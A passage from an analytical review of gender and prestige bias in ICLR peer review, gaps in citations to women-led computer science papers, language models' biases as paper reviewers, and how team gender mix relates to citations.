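The result for women was not statistically significant by itself, but when Tomkins and colleagues combined it with results from six earlier experiments, the penalty for women was significant. In one of those experiments, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind reviewers. Women did slightly better under double-blind review, but that difference could also have been due to chance. Pooling small effects that mostly point the same way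 can give a convincing result, provided that experiments with no effect were as likely to be published as the others.

The WSDM experiment also has limits. Reviewers bid for papers, so those who saw the names did not judge a random selection. Tomkins and colleagues also thought that counting any paper with a woman among its authors might have weakened the effect. They stopped the experiment before the final decisions to avoid changing any paper's chances, so it measured only bids and scores.

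Even so, it is the best evidence in computing on how reviewers respond to a woman's name, and it suggests a modest penalty. ICLR reviewers have not officially seen names since 2018, so any penalty there should be smaller.

### Equal scores and later success

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the area chairs' decisions with much more data than Tran and colleagues had. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they found the average score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance. They classed papers within half a standard deviation of that score as borderline, which gave them 10,416 of 31,711 submissions.

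ICLR accepted 47% of these borderline papers, ranging from about 12% at the bottom of the band to 86% at the top. Scores therefore still matter within the band, and a fair comparison has to hold them equal. The equal-score gap is

$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid s, G = 1) - \Pr(\text{accept} \mid s, G = 0),$$

where $s$ is the paper's average score and $G$ is 1 for the group that might face a disadvantage and 0 for the other. Ibrahim and colleagues also adjusted for field, year and the paper's length.

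A difference in acceptance rates between groups with the same review scores does not prove bias. An area chair sees more than the scores, and may reject a paper because the authors' reply failed to fix a serious error. If such problems were more common in one group's papers, that group would have a lower acceptance rate at the same scores even if area chairs were perfectly fair.

The outcome test instead compares how papers did after the decision. If area chairs demanded more of women, women's accepted papers would have cleared a higher bar and should later do better than men's accepted papers with the same scores. Some good papers by women would also have been rejected, so women's rejected papers should do better than men's rejected papers. Most outcome tests can check only one side of a decision. Police records, for instance, show what officers found on the drivers they searched but not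 what other drivers were carrying. Rejected ICLR papers stay online, so Ibrahim and colleagues could check both accepted and rejected papers.

The outcome test can also mislead. Suppose area chairs accept every paper of quality 60 or higher, and the accepted papers average 75 in one group and 70 in the other because the first group includes a few outstanding papers. The test would suggest that the first group faced a higher bar, although the bar was 60 for everyone.

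Ibrahim and colleagues therefore concluded that there was bias only if both tests indicated it. They adapted this rule from a 2025 paper by Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel, who showed that at least one of the two tests gives the correct direction of bias as long as stronger evidence of quality means the same thing for both groups. Under that condition, if both tests indicate bias against the same group, the conclusion is sound. If they disagree, bias is possible but unproven.

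The results by country show why the rule matters. ICLR accepted papers from outside the rich Western democracies at a slightly higher rate than other papers with the same scores, so these papers were not at a disadvantage. Yet those accepted later got more citations than other accepted papers with the same scores, which the outcome test alone would count as discrimination against them.

### The gender estimates

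Ibrahim and colleagues randomly split the papers into two halves and looked for each gap in both. They measured later success by citations, two kinds of novelty, how far a paper displaced earlier work and, for rejected papers, the standing of the venue that eventually published them. The table compares their estimates for two groups of papers, those with at least one woman author and those with no author from a top-25 computer science institution.

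| Gap among borderline papers | At least one woman author | No author from a top-25 institution |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores, first and second half of the data | −0.004 and −0.005 standard deviations | −0.021 and −0.017 standard deviations |
| Acceptance at equal scores, first and second half | +2.6 and −0.6 points | −0.5 and −1.6 points |
| Acceptance at equal scores, all papers | +1.0 points | −0.9 points |
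| The same, authors identifiable from a preprint | +0.5 points | −3.4 points |
| The same, no preprint before the decision | +0.6 points | −0.2 points |
| Later citations of accepted papers | +0.043 standard deviations | −0.073 standard deviations |
| Later citations of rejected papers | +0.038 standard deviations | −0.095 standard deviations |

In the first five rows, a negative number means the group did worse. In the last two, a higher standard would produce a positive number.

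Reviewers gave almost identical scores to borderline papers with and without a woman author. At equal scores, ICLR accepted papers with a woman author more often in one random half of the data and less often in the other. A real and stable bias should not change direction between the two halves. Ibrahim and colleagues also reshuffled the gender labels 9,999 times to estimate the gaps chance would produce. Only the 2.6-point gap in women's favour was larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03). In a separate analysis of the 2026 review round, they found no gender gap beyond what chance could explain.

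These results make a large penalty for women at this stage unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that their data can measure the gender gap only to within about 3.8 points either way. The 3.5-point gap that Tran and colleagues found in 2020 is within that margin.

The outcome test for gender is inconclusive. Both citation figures are positive, as they would be if women faced a higher bar, but they are tiny and have no usable margin of error. Ibrahim and colleagues clustered the papers by year to calculate the margins, and with only seven years of data the calculation failed for both figures. A second method gave a p-value of 0.017 for the accepted papers, but this was no longer significant after correction for the study's 27 outcome tests. The acceptance rates also point the other way, since ICLR accepted papers with a woman author slightly more often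 overall.

Their coding of gender adds to the uncertainty. Because a single woman author puts the whole paper in the women's group, a team of one woman and five men counts the same as a team of two women. This could hide a bias against papers with a woman as first author. In 2018, 28.5% of ICLR papers had at least one author who did not appear to be a man, according to Manzoor and Shah, and in 2020 about 10.6% had a woman as first author. Papers with a woman as first author could therefore be little more than a third of the women's group. If area chairs marked down only those papers, by 3 points, the gap between the groups would be only about 1 point, which these data could not detect.

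Papers with more authors are also more likely to be coded as including a woman. If one author in five is a woman, a paper with two authors has a 36% chance of including at least one, and a paper with six has a 74% chance. Papers with more authors tend to get more citations, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not adjust for the number of authors, so the small citation lead of the women's group may partly reflect larger teams. The researchers describe the gender results as exploratory and have not yet done their planned check of the gender labels against authors' actual genders.

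Studies of journals have also had mixed results. In economics, David Card and colleagues found in 2020 that papers by women got about a quarter more citations than similar papers by men that referees had rated equally, which suggests that women's papers had to meet a higher standard. A 2021 study of 145 journals by Flaminio Squazzoni and colleagues found no comparable penalty for women.

### Prestige and preprints

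The gap for authors from less prestigious institutions is clearer than any gender gap. In both halves of the data, ICLR accepted a smaller share of their borderline papers than of other authors' papers with the same scores. From 2019 to 2025, the gap was small enough that randomly reshuffling the labels fairly often produced one as large (p = 0.27). In the 2026 round, the gap was 2.8 points and was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.033).

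Almost all of the gap came from papers posted as preprints before the decision. The gap was 3.4 points for these papers and 0.2 points for the others. Posting a preprint does not change the evidence of quality in the anonymous manuscript, so the difference suggests that some area chairs recognised papers and were influenced by where they came from. They need not have broken any rules, since they may have read the preprints earlier. Another explanation is that authors who post early differ from those who wait, for example in how confident they are.

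Tran and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020. Being visible on arXiv during review gave papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell an advantage equivalent to raising their average score by 0.67 points, while papers from institutions outside the top ten gained almost nothing.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that less prestigious authors faced a higher bar. A higher bar would have led to these authors' accepted papers being cited more than those from top institutions, but they were later cited less. Area chairs may have been using an institution's reputation as a reasonably accurate guide to quality. However, citations are a poor test of this because readers may also prefer to cite famous institutions.

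The size of the gap, and even its direction, depends on which institutions count as prestigious. The gap almost vanished when Ibrahim and colleagues used the top 10 institutions instead of the top 25. In *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ranked papers by how many papers ICLR had accepted from their institutions. They matched 1,585 borderline papers in the top 30% with similar papers from the rest. ICLR accepted 51.2% of the papers from the higher-ranked institutions and 53.7% of the others, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050).

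Preprints usually reveal first names as well as institutions. If area chairs marked women down whenever they recognised the authors, papers with a woman author should have done worse when there was a preprint. The gender gap was almost the same with a preprint (+0.5 points) as without one (+0.6 points). This comparison is more informative about gender bias than the overall gap, because area chairs could learn the authors' names more easily when there was a preprint. It still groups together all papers with a woman author, so it could hide a penalty limited to women who are first authors.

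### Language models as reviewers

Reviewers increasingly use language models for part of their work. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, cite an estimate that such models may have substantially changed up to 17% of the sentences in reviews at top computer science conferences. The organisers of ICLR 2025 tested a system that gave reviewers automated feedback, and 27% of the reviewers revised their reviews in response.

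A model is easier to test for bias than a person because it can judge the same paper many times under different names, with no memory of earlier attempts. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers from ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. Each paper had a single invented author, and only the author's name or university changed. They paired men's and women's names with either MIT or the University of Gondar in Ethiopia.

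The table gives results for five of the models on papers that ICLR accepted. Each pair of numbers shows the percentage of comparisons in which the first version got the higher rating, then the percentage in which the second did. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Stronger / weaker university | Man / woman at MIT | Man / woman at Gondar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 | 14.7 / 12.5 | 14.1 / 14.2 |
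| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 / 6.2 | 7.8 / 10.0 | 9.7 / 12.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 18.0 | 13.3 / 19.1 |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 | 5.2 / 6.2 | 5.1 / 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 | 2.8 / 1.4 | 2.1 / 2.1 |

All nine models gave higher ratings to authors from stronger universities more often than to those from weaker ones. The effects of gender were smaller and differed between models, but clear preferences more often favoured women. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggested that developers may have overcorrected when training some models to avoid bias against women.

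They also looked at the probabilities a model gave to each possible rating before choosing one, and found preferences that the final ratings partly hid. For the University of Gondar, for example, Mistral Small's probabilities favoured the woman in 54.0% of comparisons on accepted papers and the man in 35.6%.

Howell and colleagues tested only GPT-4o mini, but on a much larger scale. They took ten recent articles from a leading general science journal, attached combinations of 40 invented names and four American universities, and collected 402,500 responses from the model acting as editor and reviewer. The overall effects of gender were at most 0.3%. However, women did worse relative to men at less prestigious universities than at prestigious ones. The difference was 0.6% in the reviewer's scores and 1.6 percentage points in its recommendations to reject, and both remained significant after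 correcting for the number of tests.

The two studies therefore disagree about the same model. In the tests by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating to women slightly more often than to men at both the more and the less prestigious university. The studies used different papers, names, universities and instructions, any of which might explain the disagreement. Both tested models that are now old, so their results are weak evidence of how current models treat women's names.

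Removing the names from a paper may not stop a model from identifying who wrote it. Before their main test, Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could correctly identify who wrote six of the ten articles, although the journal had published them after the model's training ended. Earlier versions and news coverage were already in its training data. They had to reword the titles and abstracts before the model could no longer identify the papers. A reviewer who pastes an anonymous submission into a chatbot is unlikely to do this.

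## Citations to papers by women and by men

After a conference accepts a paper, the paper's standing depends largely on how many other researchers cite it. A small but consistent difference in citations between women and men can therefore add up over a career.

According to Wu's *The gender citation gap*, researchers measure the difference by comparing citations of individual articles, comparing scholars' career totals, or counting the men and women in reference lists. These methods can give different answers. In York University's *why are women cited less than men* (2024), Wu summarised a review of almost all fields as finding that women receive fewer citations in total, but not fewer per article. Someone who writes fewer papers has a lower total even if each paper is cited as often as anyone else's. In computer science, however, women's articles are also cited less.

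The most detailed evidence for this comes from Nakajima and colleagues, who combined two open publication databases, DBLP and OpenAlex, to get 394,432 computer science papers and 752,742 citations between them, all made since 1990. They sorted the papers by the gender of the first and last authors. Men-led papers, with men in both positions or a man as the only author, made up 75.6%. Women-led papers, defined the same way, made up 5.5%. The other 18.9% had a woman in one position and a man in the other.

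### Three reference models

In these data, women-led papers received 1.66 citations on average and men-led papers 1.99. Part of that difference comes from factors unrelated to how people choose references, such as publication date. Women-led papers tend to be more recent, so fewer later papers could have cited them. A reference model estimates how many citations each group would have received if gender had played no part.

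All three models keep the number of citations each paper makes, but replace every cited paper with another picked at random from a pool of candidates. They differ in which papers are in the pool.

The random-draws model, which Jordan Dworkin and colleagues introduced in 2020 to study neuroscience, has the widest pool. The pool contains every paper up to ten years older than the citing paper, except those by the same authors or by collaborators of the first or last author. Nakajima and colleagues also removed citations to the excluded papers from the real data.

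The homophilic-draws model only allows a cited paper to be replaced by one from the same country, on the same research topic and from a venue of the same rank. This accounts for citation homophily, the tendency of papers to cite others with similar characteristics.

The preferential-draws model also requires the replacement to have collected about as many citations by then as the original. This allows for the Matthew effect, in which papers with many citations attract more. The model works from the oldest paper to the newest, because each paper's simulated count depends on the draws before it.

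The researchers ran each model 100 times and used the average as the expected number of citations. Over- or under-citation is then

$$\frac{n_{\text{obs}} - \mu}{\mu},$$

where $n_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of citations a group really received and $\mu$ the expected number. Women-led conference papers received 11,520 citations, and the preferential-draws model predicted about 13,012. The difference, −1,492, divided by 13,012 gives −0.115, so these papers received 11.5% too few. Women-led journal papers received 24,367 citations against an expected 25,326, which is 3.8% too few.

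A gap counted as significant if it was more than 3.09 standard deviations from the average of the 100 runs. This threshold rules out chance in the random replacements as the cause, but not errors in the gender labels or a skewed selection of papers.

### Who cites women-led papers

The table shows how far each kind of citing paper over- or under-cited women-led papers.

| Citing papers | Random draws | Homophilic draws | Preferential draws |
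|---|---|---|---|
| Men-led | −26.4% | −11.9% | −11.3% |
| Man first, woman last | +14.4% | −0.3% | −1.0% |
| Woman first, man last | +21.4% | +0.5% | −0.2% |
| Women-led | +118.9% | +12.5% | +9.7% |
| All papers | −9.6% | −6.3% | −6.3% |

Matching on country, topic and venue rank reduces the overall shortfall by about a third, from 10.1% to 6.3%. (The 10.1% comes from the article's text, while the 9.6% in the table is calculated from the counts in its supplement.) Matching on earlier citations as well makes no further difference, so the Matthew effect among papers explains little of the gap.

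Women-led papers cite one another more than twice as often as they would if citations were random, mostly because they share topics, countries and venues. After the models adjust for these factors, only men-led papers still cite women-led papers much less than expected. Men-led papers make three-quarters of all citations, so they largely determine the total. Under the preferential-draws model, women-led papers received 2,405 fewer citations than expected. Men-led papers gave them 2,779 fewer than expected and women-led papers gave them 423 more, while the two mixed groups cited them almost exactly as often as expected.

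That is about one missing citation for every nine women-led papers. The number is small partly because both the citing and the cited paper had to pass every filter, which left only 3% of the 23.3 million citations the researchers started with. In percentage terms, a women-led paper that would otherwise have received 100 citations received about 94.

To test whether something other than gender explained how often papers cited women-led work, Nakajima and colleagues paired 10,985 women-led papers with men-led papers from the same year, country and subfield that made the same number of citations. The men-led papers still cited women-led work 10.7% less than expected, while the women-led papers cited it 7.8% more than expected.

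Men-led papers with a prominent male author, meaning one among the top 1% of men by citations, under-cited women-led papers by 19.2%, compared with 11.6% for similar papers without one. Women-led papers without a prominent author over-cited other women-led papers by 18.7%, while those with one under-cited them by 2.8%. The researchers suggest that prominent women may adopt the citing habits of a male-dominated field, but they did not test this, and the comparison used only 741 pairs.

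The p-values for these paired comparisons are not very informative. The test divides the spread of the results by the square root of the number of repetitions, so repeating the matching more often would make almost any difference significant. One result is also unusable for now because the article contradicts itself. Men who work mostly with other men under-cite women-led papers more than other men do, according to the article's text, but the supplementary table shows the reverse (10.9% against 15.9%).

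### Conferences, artificial intelligence and the trend over time

The next table compares the number of citations women-led papers received in different parts of computer science with the number the preferential-draws model predicts. The conference ranks come from CORE, an Australasian ranking that puts ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in its top tier.

| Women-led papers | Citations received | Expected | Difference |
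|---|---|---|---|
| All conferences | 11,520 | 13,012 | −11.5% |
| Top-ranked conferences | 4,391 | 5,360 | −18.1% |
| All journals | 24,367 | 25,326 | −3.8% |
| Top-quarter journals | 16,138 | 17,130 | −5.8% |
| Artificial intelligence | 6,324 | 7,000 | −9.7% |
| Computer vision | 1,787 | 2,209 | −19.1% |
| Human–computer interaction | 1,412 | 1,535 | −8.0% |
| Software | 464 | 678 | −31.6% |

The citation gap is widest at top-ranked conferences, where machine-learning researchers most want to publish. These conferences published fewer than 8% of the women-led papers but account for 40% of the missing citations. The gap was 2.5% at second-ranked conferences, which could be due to chance, and 10.0% at third-ranked ones, so it does not rise steadily with prestige.

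Citations are also more imbalanced in conference papers than in journal papers. Men-led conference papers gave women-led work 18.3% too few citations, compared with 9.5% for similar men-led journal papers. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that tight deadlines and page limits lead authors to cite names they already know, especially outside their own speciality. In physics, Erin Teich and colleagues found a larger imbalance when authors cited work on less familiar topics, which fits this idea. Nobody has tested the idea for computer science conferences.

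The citation gap for women-led papers is 9.7% in artificial intelligence, slightly larger than in computer science as a whole. The gap in computer vision is much larger. Women-led papers make up 5.2% of papers in artificial intelligence and 3.2% in computer vision. Across the 11 subfields, the gap tended to be smaller where women-led papers were more common, but with so few subfields the correlation of 0.455 could easily be due to chance. Across 172 narrower topics, the correlation was only 0.202.

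*Quantifying gendered citation imbalance in computer science conferences* (Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 99,329 conference papers from 2000 to 2020, found a much larger gap. Women-led papers received 31.4% fewer citations than the random-draws model predicted, and 21.2% fewer after matching on country, topic and conference rank. The later study also found that women-led papers were under-cited, but its conference figure was 11.5%. It covers more years, starts from newer copies of the databases and excludes more citations between people who know each other. It is not clear which of these changes lowered the figure.

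Between 1990 and 2023, the share of papers with a woman as first or last author rose from 15% to 33%, while the shortfall in citations to these papers stayed roughly the same. In neuroscience, by contrast, Dworkin and colleagues found that the citation imbalance was growing as the field became more diverse.

### What the models leave out

None of the models measures the quality of a paper. Two papers can match on country, topic, venue rank and earlier citations while one contains a much better idea. Venue rank is a rough substitute for quality, since both papers passed review at venues of similar standing, but review scores would be a better one. At ICLR, accepted borderline papers with at least one woman author later received about as many citations as others with the same scores. That group is much broader than women-led papers.

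The number of authors is another omission, and it probably affects women-led papers more than any other group. A paper by a woman alone counts as women-led, whereas a team's paper counts only if women are both first and last author. Suppose one paper in ten has a single author and women are 19% of authors in every position. Of 100 papers, 1.9 would then be by a woman alone and 3.2 by teams with women in both positions. More than a third of the women-led papers would have a single author, compared with about an eighth of the men-led ones. Papers with one author usually get fewer citations, so single authorship may explain some of the shortfall.

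This would also help to explain why the mixed groups, which contain no single-author papers, have such small gaps. Papers with a woman first and a man last received 1.9% fewer citations than expected, and those with a man first and a woman last 0.5% fewer. But this does not easily explain why the gap is largest at top-ranked conferences, where very few people publish alone.

The 2,900 topics in the final data may be too broad, since men and women could work on different questions within the same topic. According to a study by Samantha Kleinberg and Jessecae Marsh that Nakajima and colleagues cite, women are more common in applied research, and computing faculty rated applied researchers as less likely to publish or win funding. Alexander Tekles and colleagues found that in biology and medicine, most of the tendency to cite authors of one's own gender disappeared after they matched closely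 on topic.

The tendency to favour one's own gender also varies between topics. Lerner, Wittek and Heiberger (2026), in *Do Network Mechanisms in Science Vary Across Research Topics?*, analysed about 590,000 cancer papers in 32 topics and found that this tendency was stronger in older topics. For the network effects they studied, the standard deviation between topics was 30% to 70% of the average effect. A single percentage for the citation gap in artificial intelligence could therefore be an average of topics with no gap and topics with a large one.

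Very fine matching, however, would shrink the gap whether or not topic was the cause, because the pool of replacements always includes the paper that was really cited. If no other paper has the same topic, country and venue rank, the model reproduces the real citation, which then adds nothing to the gap. An average topic has about 136 papers before they are split by country and rank, so some of the fall from 10.1% to 6.3% may come from small pools.

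The models account for only some forms of self-promotion. Adding self-citations back increased the shortfall in men-led papers' citations of women-led papers from 11.4% to 15.8%, but the overall shortfall shrank from 6.4% to 5.0% because women-led papers also cite their own authors' work. The models cannot account for researchers giving more talks, emailing a paper to colleagues or advertising it on X.

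Most Chinese authors are missing from the data because the software could not infer their gender. They made up 16.2% of the authors whose country was known, but only 1.8% of those whose gender the software could also infer. Their absence matters more for machine learning than for most of computer science.

### The careers of AI researchers

Comparisons of researchers, unlike comparisons of papers, also reflect how long people work and how much they publish. *Voices of Her*, by Ding and colleagues, reports a median of 414 citations for women and 475 for all researchers. The gap between women and men is probably larger, because the figure for all researchers includes women and also unclassified researchers, who had slightly fewer citations.

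The gap in citations grows towards the top. Women had 1,165 citations against 1,345 at the 75th percentile, and 1,762 against 2,130 on average. The most-cited woman had 209,549 citations, while the most-cited researcher had 533,757. Women had 8% fewer citations at the 25th percentile, 13% fewer at both the median and the 75th percentile, and 17% fewer on average. The average depends heavily on a few famous people.

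A good part of the gap in average citations comes from women having written fewer papers, with an average of 60 compared with 67 for all researchers, or 11% fewer. Their papers also received about 6% fewer citations each. Together these differences come to roughly 16%, close to the whole gap. Women were more likely to work at one of the ten most common organisations in the data, such as Google, Stanford or MIT (16% against 6.6%), so weaker employers are unlikely to explain the gap.

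Ding and colleagues compared researchers in six groups, based on years since their first paper. In four of the groups, the median woman's citations were within about 7% of the overall median. The difference was larger in the other two groups, which covered people 6 to 15 years past their first paper.

Women made up 14.5% of women's co-authors, against 9.6% for all researchers. They were 18% of first authors when the last author was a man and 36% when the last author was a woman. Since the last author often supervises the first, senior women seem to train or attract more women than senior men do. Researchers often cite their collaborators and their collaborators' students, because they know their work.

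Among the 4,599 most-cited papers in Ding and colleagues' sample, 2,309 had mostly male authors and 285 had mostly female authors. This gap mainly reflects how few papers have mostly female authors, though Ding and colleagues present it as a very large disparity. Women were first authors of 305 of the most-cited papers and men of 1,337, so women made up 19% of the first authors whose gender was classified. That is about the same as women's share of the researchers, so by this measure women do not appear underrepresented among the most-cited papers.

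The papers also differed slightly in style. Women's abstracts were longer (160 words against 153) and contained a little more positive language. Their titles were longer and slightly more often catchy (using a question, a quotation or a joke). Women's and men's papers had the same automatic scores for proposing a new dataset or reporting record results. The differences in style are tiny compared with the variation among women or among men, and the researchers did not test whether they affect citations.

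### The 2020 study of language-processing papers

*Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (Mohammad, 2020) was an early attempt to measure the gender gap in one branch of AI. Mohammad matched papers in the Association for Computational Linguistics' archive with their Google Scholar citations, and took authors' genders from a hand-checked list and from first names. He limited the citation analysis to 26,949 papers published between 1965 and 2016, so that each had at least two and a half years to be cited.

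Papers with a woman as first author had 37.6 citations on average, and those with a man as first author had 50.4. The medians were much closer, at 11 and 13, so a small number of very highly cited papers by men produced much of the difference in averages.

Women's papers from before 1990 had more citations on average than men's. Men's papers from the 1990s were clearly ahead, but the gap narrowed for papers from the 2000s and again for those from 2010 to 2016. The last narrowing may be partly because recent papers had not yet had time to become famous.

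Mohammad tested two simple explanations for the gap, one of which was that women were newer to the field. If that were the cause, the gap should disappear among people at the same career stage, but women's papers had fewer citations at every stage. The gap was largest in the fourth year after an author's first paper in the archive and smallest in the seventh.

If the gap arose only because women worked in less popular areas, it should disappear within each area. He used pairs of words in titles, such as "machine translation", to identify 66 research areas. Men's papers had more citations in 54 of them. The exceptions included sentiment analysis, information extraction and neural networks. Choice of area therefore cannot explain the whole gap, but the areas are broad and overlap, and he tested career stage and area only separately. Citing other research, he attributed the gap largely to unfair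 treatment, but his own data could not distinguish this from other explanations.

### Biased citing, seniority and clustering

The most direct explanation is that researchers value women's work less. In an experiment that Bittmann and Bornmann cite, Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick and colleagues showed scholars identical abstracts under men's or women's names. The scholars rated the work higher under a man's name, particularly on subjects that people associate with men, as they do computing. Such bias would explain why men-led papers still under-cite women-led ones after matching, and why the gap is so wide at the most competitive conferences.

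Prejudice against women's names explains the results for mixed teams less well. A citation in the text usually names only the first author, so this prejudice should reduce citations to women-led papers only slightly more than to papers with a woman first and a man last. But the shortfalls were 6.3% and 1.9% respectively. Many reference lists also shorten first names to initials, which hides gender from readers who do not already know the author. Bias could still operate through reputation, if researchers remember a senior woman's work less readily than a man's, but then papers with a man first and a woman last should also be cited less than expected, and they hardly are.

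A second explanation is that women have shorter careers and publish less. *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines* (Huang, Gates and colleagues, 2019) found that women and men published at similar rates per year, and that matching them on career length cut the gap in total publications from 47.0% to 12.4%. *Gender Disparities in Science?* (Jadidi, Karimi and colleagues, 2017) found very similar output for women and men at the same career stage in computer science.

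*Individual and gender inequality in computer science* (Lietz, Jadidi and colleagues, 2023) followed about 300,000 people who published their first computer science paper between 1970 and 2000, each over 15 years. Among people who started in the same year, men published significantly more than women in 55% of the comparisons, and women never published significantly more than men. Citations differed significantly in only 19% of the comparisons. Where there was a citation gap, its size correlated strongly with that of the publication gap (0.91). Among people who had not dropped out of publishing, the pattern disappeared.

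Leaving out researchers who quit could hide bias if women quit because their work was rarely cited. Lietz and colleagues found little sign of that. The number of citations in a researcher's first three years did not predict whether they left, and women were more likely to leave than men with equal early records. Among those who stayed, being a woman still predicted slightly smaller growth in citations, but this effect was about a tenth the size of that of early output.

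Seniority and output therefore explain much of the difference in career totals, including most of what *Voices of Her* measured. They do not directly explain why individual women-led papers receive fewer citations than expected. They could have an indirect effect, because senior authors' names may attract readers and the reference models account for a paper's earlier citations but not its authors' fame. Mohammad's results are evidence against this in language processing, where the gap appeared at every career stage. The data from Lietz and colleagues also end in 2014, before most of today's machine-learning researchers had started publishing.

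The third explanation is that people cite work they know, and men and women cluster in different topics, countries and circles of collaborators. This can reduce citations to women even if no one undervalues their work. If both groups lean equally towards citing their own, the smaller group receives less than its proportional share of citations. For example, if 80 men-led and 20 women-led papers each cite ten others with no such leaning, women-led papers receive 200 of the 1,000 citations. If each group instead gives its own papers five percentage points more of its citations, women-led papers receive 15% of the 800 citations from men-led papers, or 120, and 25% of the 200 from women-led papers, or 50. The total is 170, a shortfall of 15%. If the groups were the same size, the two leanings would cancel out.

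Clustering accounts for the third of the citation shortfall that disappears when papers are matched, and for nearly all of women's apparent preference for citing one another. It is also consistent with the finding that mixed teams cite women-led papers at the expected rate, since these teams belong to both circles. It explains the trend less well, because a constant tendency to cite within one's own circle should reduce women's citations less as their share of papers rises, yet the shortfall has not shrunk.

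Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations*, model a growing network of authors in which most citations go to people who already have many, and each group can favour its own. In the model, the larger group's early advantage compounds, so adding more women is often not enough to close the gap. They also found that women received less recognition relative to what they gave in all six large fields they examined, with psychology closest to parity and political science and economics furthest from it. The six fields do not include computer science, where Nakajima and colleagues found that allowing for papers' earlier citations made almost no difference. This suggests that any compounding there happens through authors' reputations and not through individual papers.

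Clustering and bias are also hard to separate in principle. A man who cites only his friends' papers may judge every paper he reads fairly, but the outcome is still unfair if women find it harder to join his circle. Matching papers on their authors' co-author networks would then remove some of the bias from the measured gap, along with the harmless differences. An experiment could avoid the problem by giving researchers a list of relevant papers while they write, showing the authors' names to a random half of the researchers, and checking which papers each group cites.

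## Mixed-gender research teams: topics and impact

Comparing papers led by women with papers led by men leaves out everyone between the first and last author. Other researchers have looked at whole teams and asked whether mixed-gender teams get more citations and whether they study different subjects.

### The inverted U in language processing

Zhang, Zeng and Zhao (2025), in *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?*, examined 15,337 papers published between 1979 and 2021 at the three leading conferences in natural language processing. Of the 14,004 papers with more than one author, 52.6% had both women and men, 44.7% had only men and 2.7% had only women. Women were 22.2% of authors in natural language processing and 35.5% in the 14 library and information science journals studied for comparison.

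They measured the mix of a team with the Blau index, named after the sociologist Peter Blau. With two genders it is

$$B = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of women. The index is 0 for a team of one gender and 0.5 for an even split. One woman among nine men scores 0.18, and so does one man among nine women.

Their measure of impact was the number of citations on Google Scholar in the two years after publication. Since many papers get none and a few get hundreds, they added one to each count and took the logarithm, which turns equal percentage differences into equal steps. They then estimated how citations vary with the mix of the team when other factors stay the same. For language processing, the main terms were

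$$\ln(c+1) = 0.844B - 2.288B^2 + 0.222S + 0.247R + \dots,$$

where $c$ is the number of citations, $S$ is 1 for teams of six or more authors and 0 for smaller ones, and $R$ is 1 if the paper has an institution in the top 500. The remaining terms cover the number of institutions, international collaboration, topic and year.

The coefficient on $B$ is positive and the one on $B^2$ is negative, so citations rise and then fall as the mix becomes more even. They peak at $B = 0.844/(2 \times 2.288) = 0.184$, where one gender makes up about 10% of the authors. In library science the peak was at about 11%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the best share for the minority gender is 5% to 15%, and offered this as guidance for building teams. The regression gives only the peak, and the range comes from the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who classed groups with a minority of that size as "skewed".

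Small teams cannot have a gender minority of 10%, so the table applies the equation to teams with a single woman or a single man. It compares them with single-gender teams on the same side of the six-author threshold.

| Authors | Minority share | Blau index | Predicted citations against a one-gender team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | −14% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.44 | −7% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.38 | −1% |
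| 5 | 20% | 0.32 | +4% |
| 6 | 17% | 0.28 | +6% |
| 7 | 14% | 0.24 | +7% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.18 | +8% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.10 | +6% |

Only a team of seven or more can fall within the range Zhang and colleagues recommend, but most of the multi-author papers they studied have two to four authors. For teams of that size, their equation predicts that a mixed team gets fewer citations than a one-gender team, or about the same number.

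### What team size does to the curve

Larger teams tend to get more citations. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for team size, but only by dividing teams into those with fewer than six authors and those with six or more. Their regression therefore treats a team of six the same as a team of twenty.

This matters because the Blau index depends heavily on team size. Suppose that gender had no effect and each extra author brought 4% more citations. Among the smaller teams, those with an even split have two or four authors, while those with a 20% minority all have five. The five-author teams would get about 12% more citations than the two-author teams, and the difference would show up in the regression as an effect of gender mix.

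Team size would also lower the other end of the curve, because small teams are more often of one gender. If authors teamed up at random and 22% were women, about 65% of two-author teams would have one gender, compared with 13% of eight-author teams. Papers with an index of 0 or 0.5 would come mostly from small teams, and those in between from larger ones, so team size alone could produce an inverted U.

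Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with citations over five years, without papers from before 2000, and with entropy, another measure of diversity. The inverted U appeared each time, but every version used the same two size classes, so none of these checks addresses the problem. With entropy, the peak moved to a minority share of about 7%, or one person in a team of 14. Such teams are rare in the data, so the position of the peak depends largely on the curve Zhang and colleagues chose to fit.

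The optimum might hold among teams of exactly the same size, but the researchers did not report that comparison. Without adjustment, the Blau index had almost no correlation with citations (−0.007 in language processing and 0.003 in library science). The library-science curve is also weaker, because the estimate that makes it rise was only marginally significant with two-year citations and not statistically significant with five-year citations.

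Growing teams may also explain why mixed teams in the language-processing papers have become more common since 2015, while the average mixed team has become less balanced. A larger team is more likely to include a woman, but she makes up a smaller share of it.

### Medicine, biology and artificial intelligence

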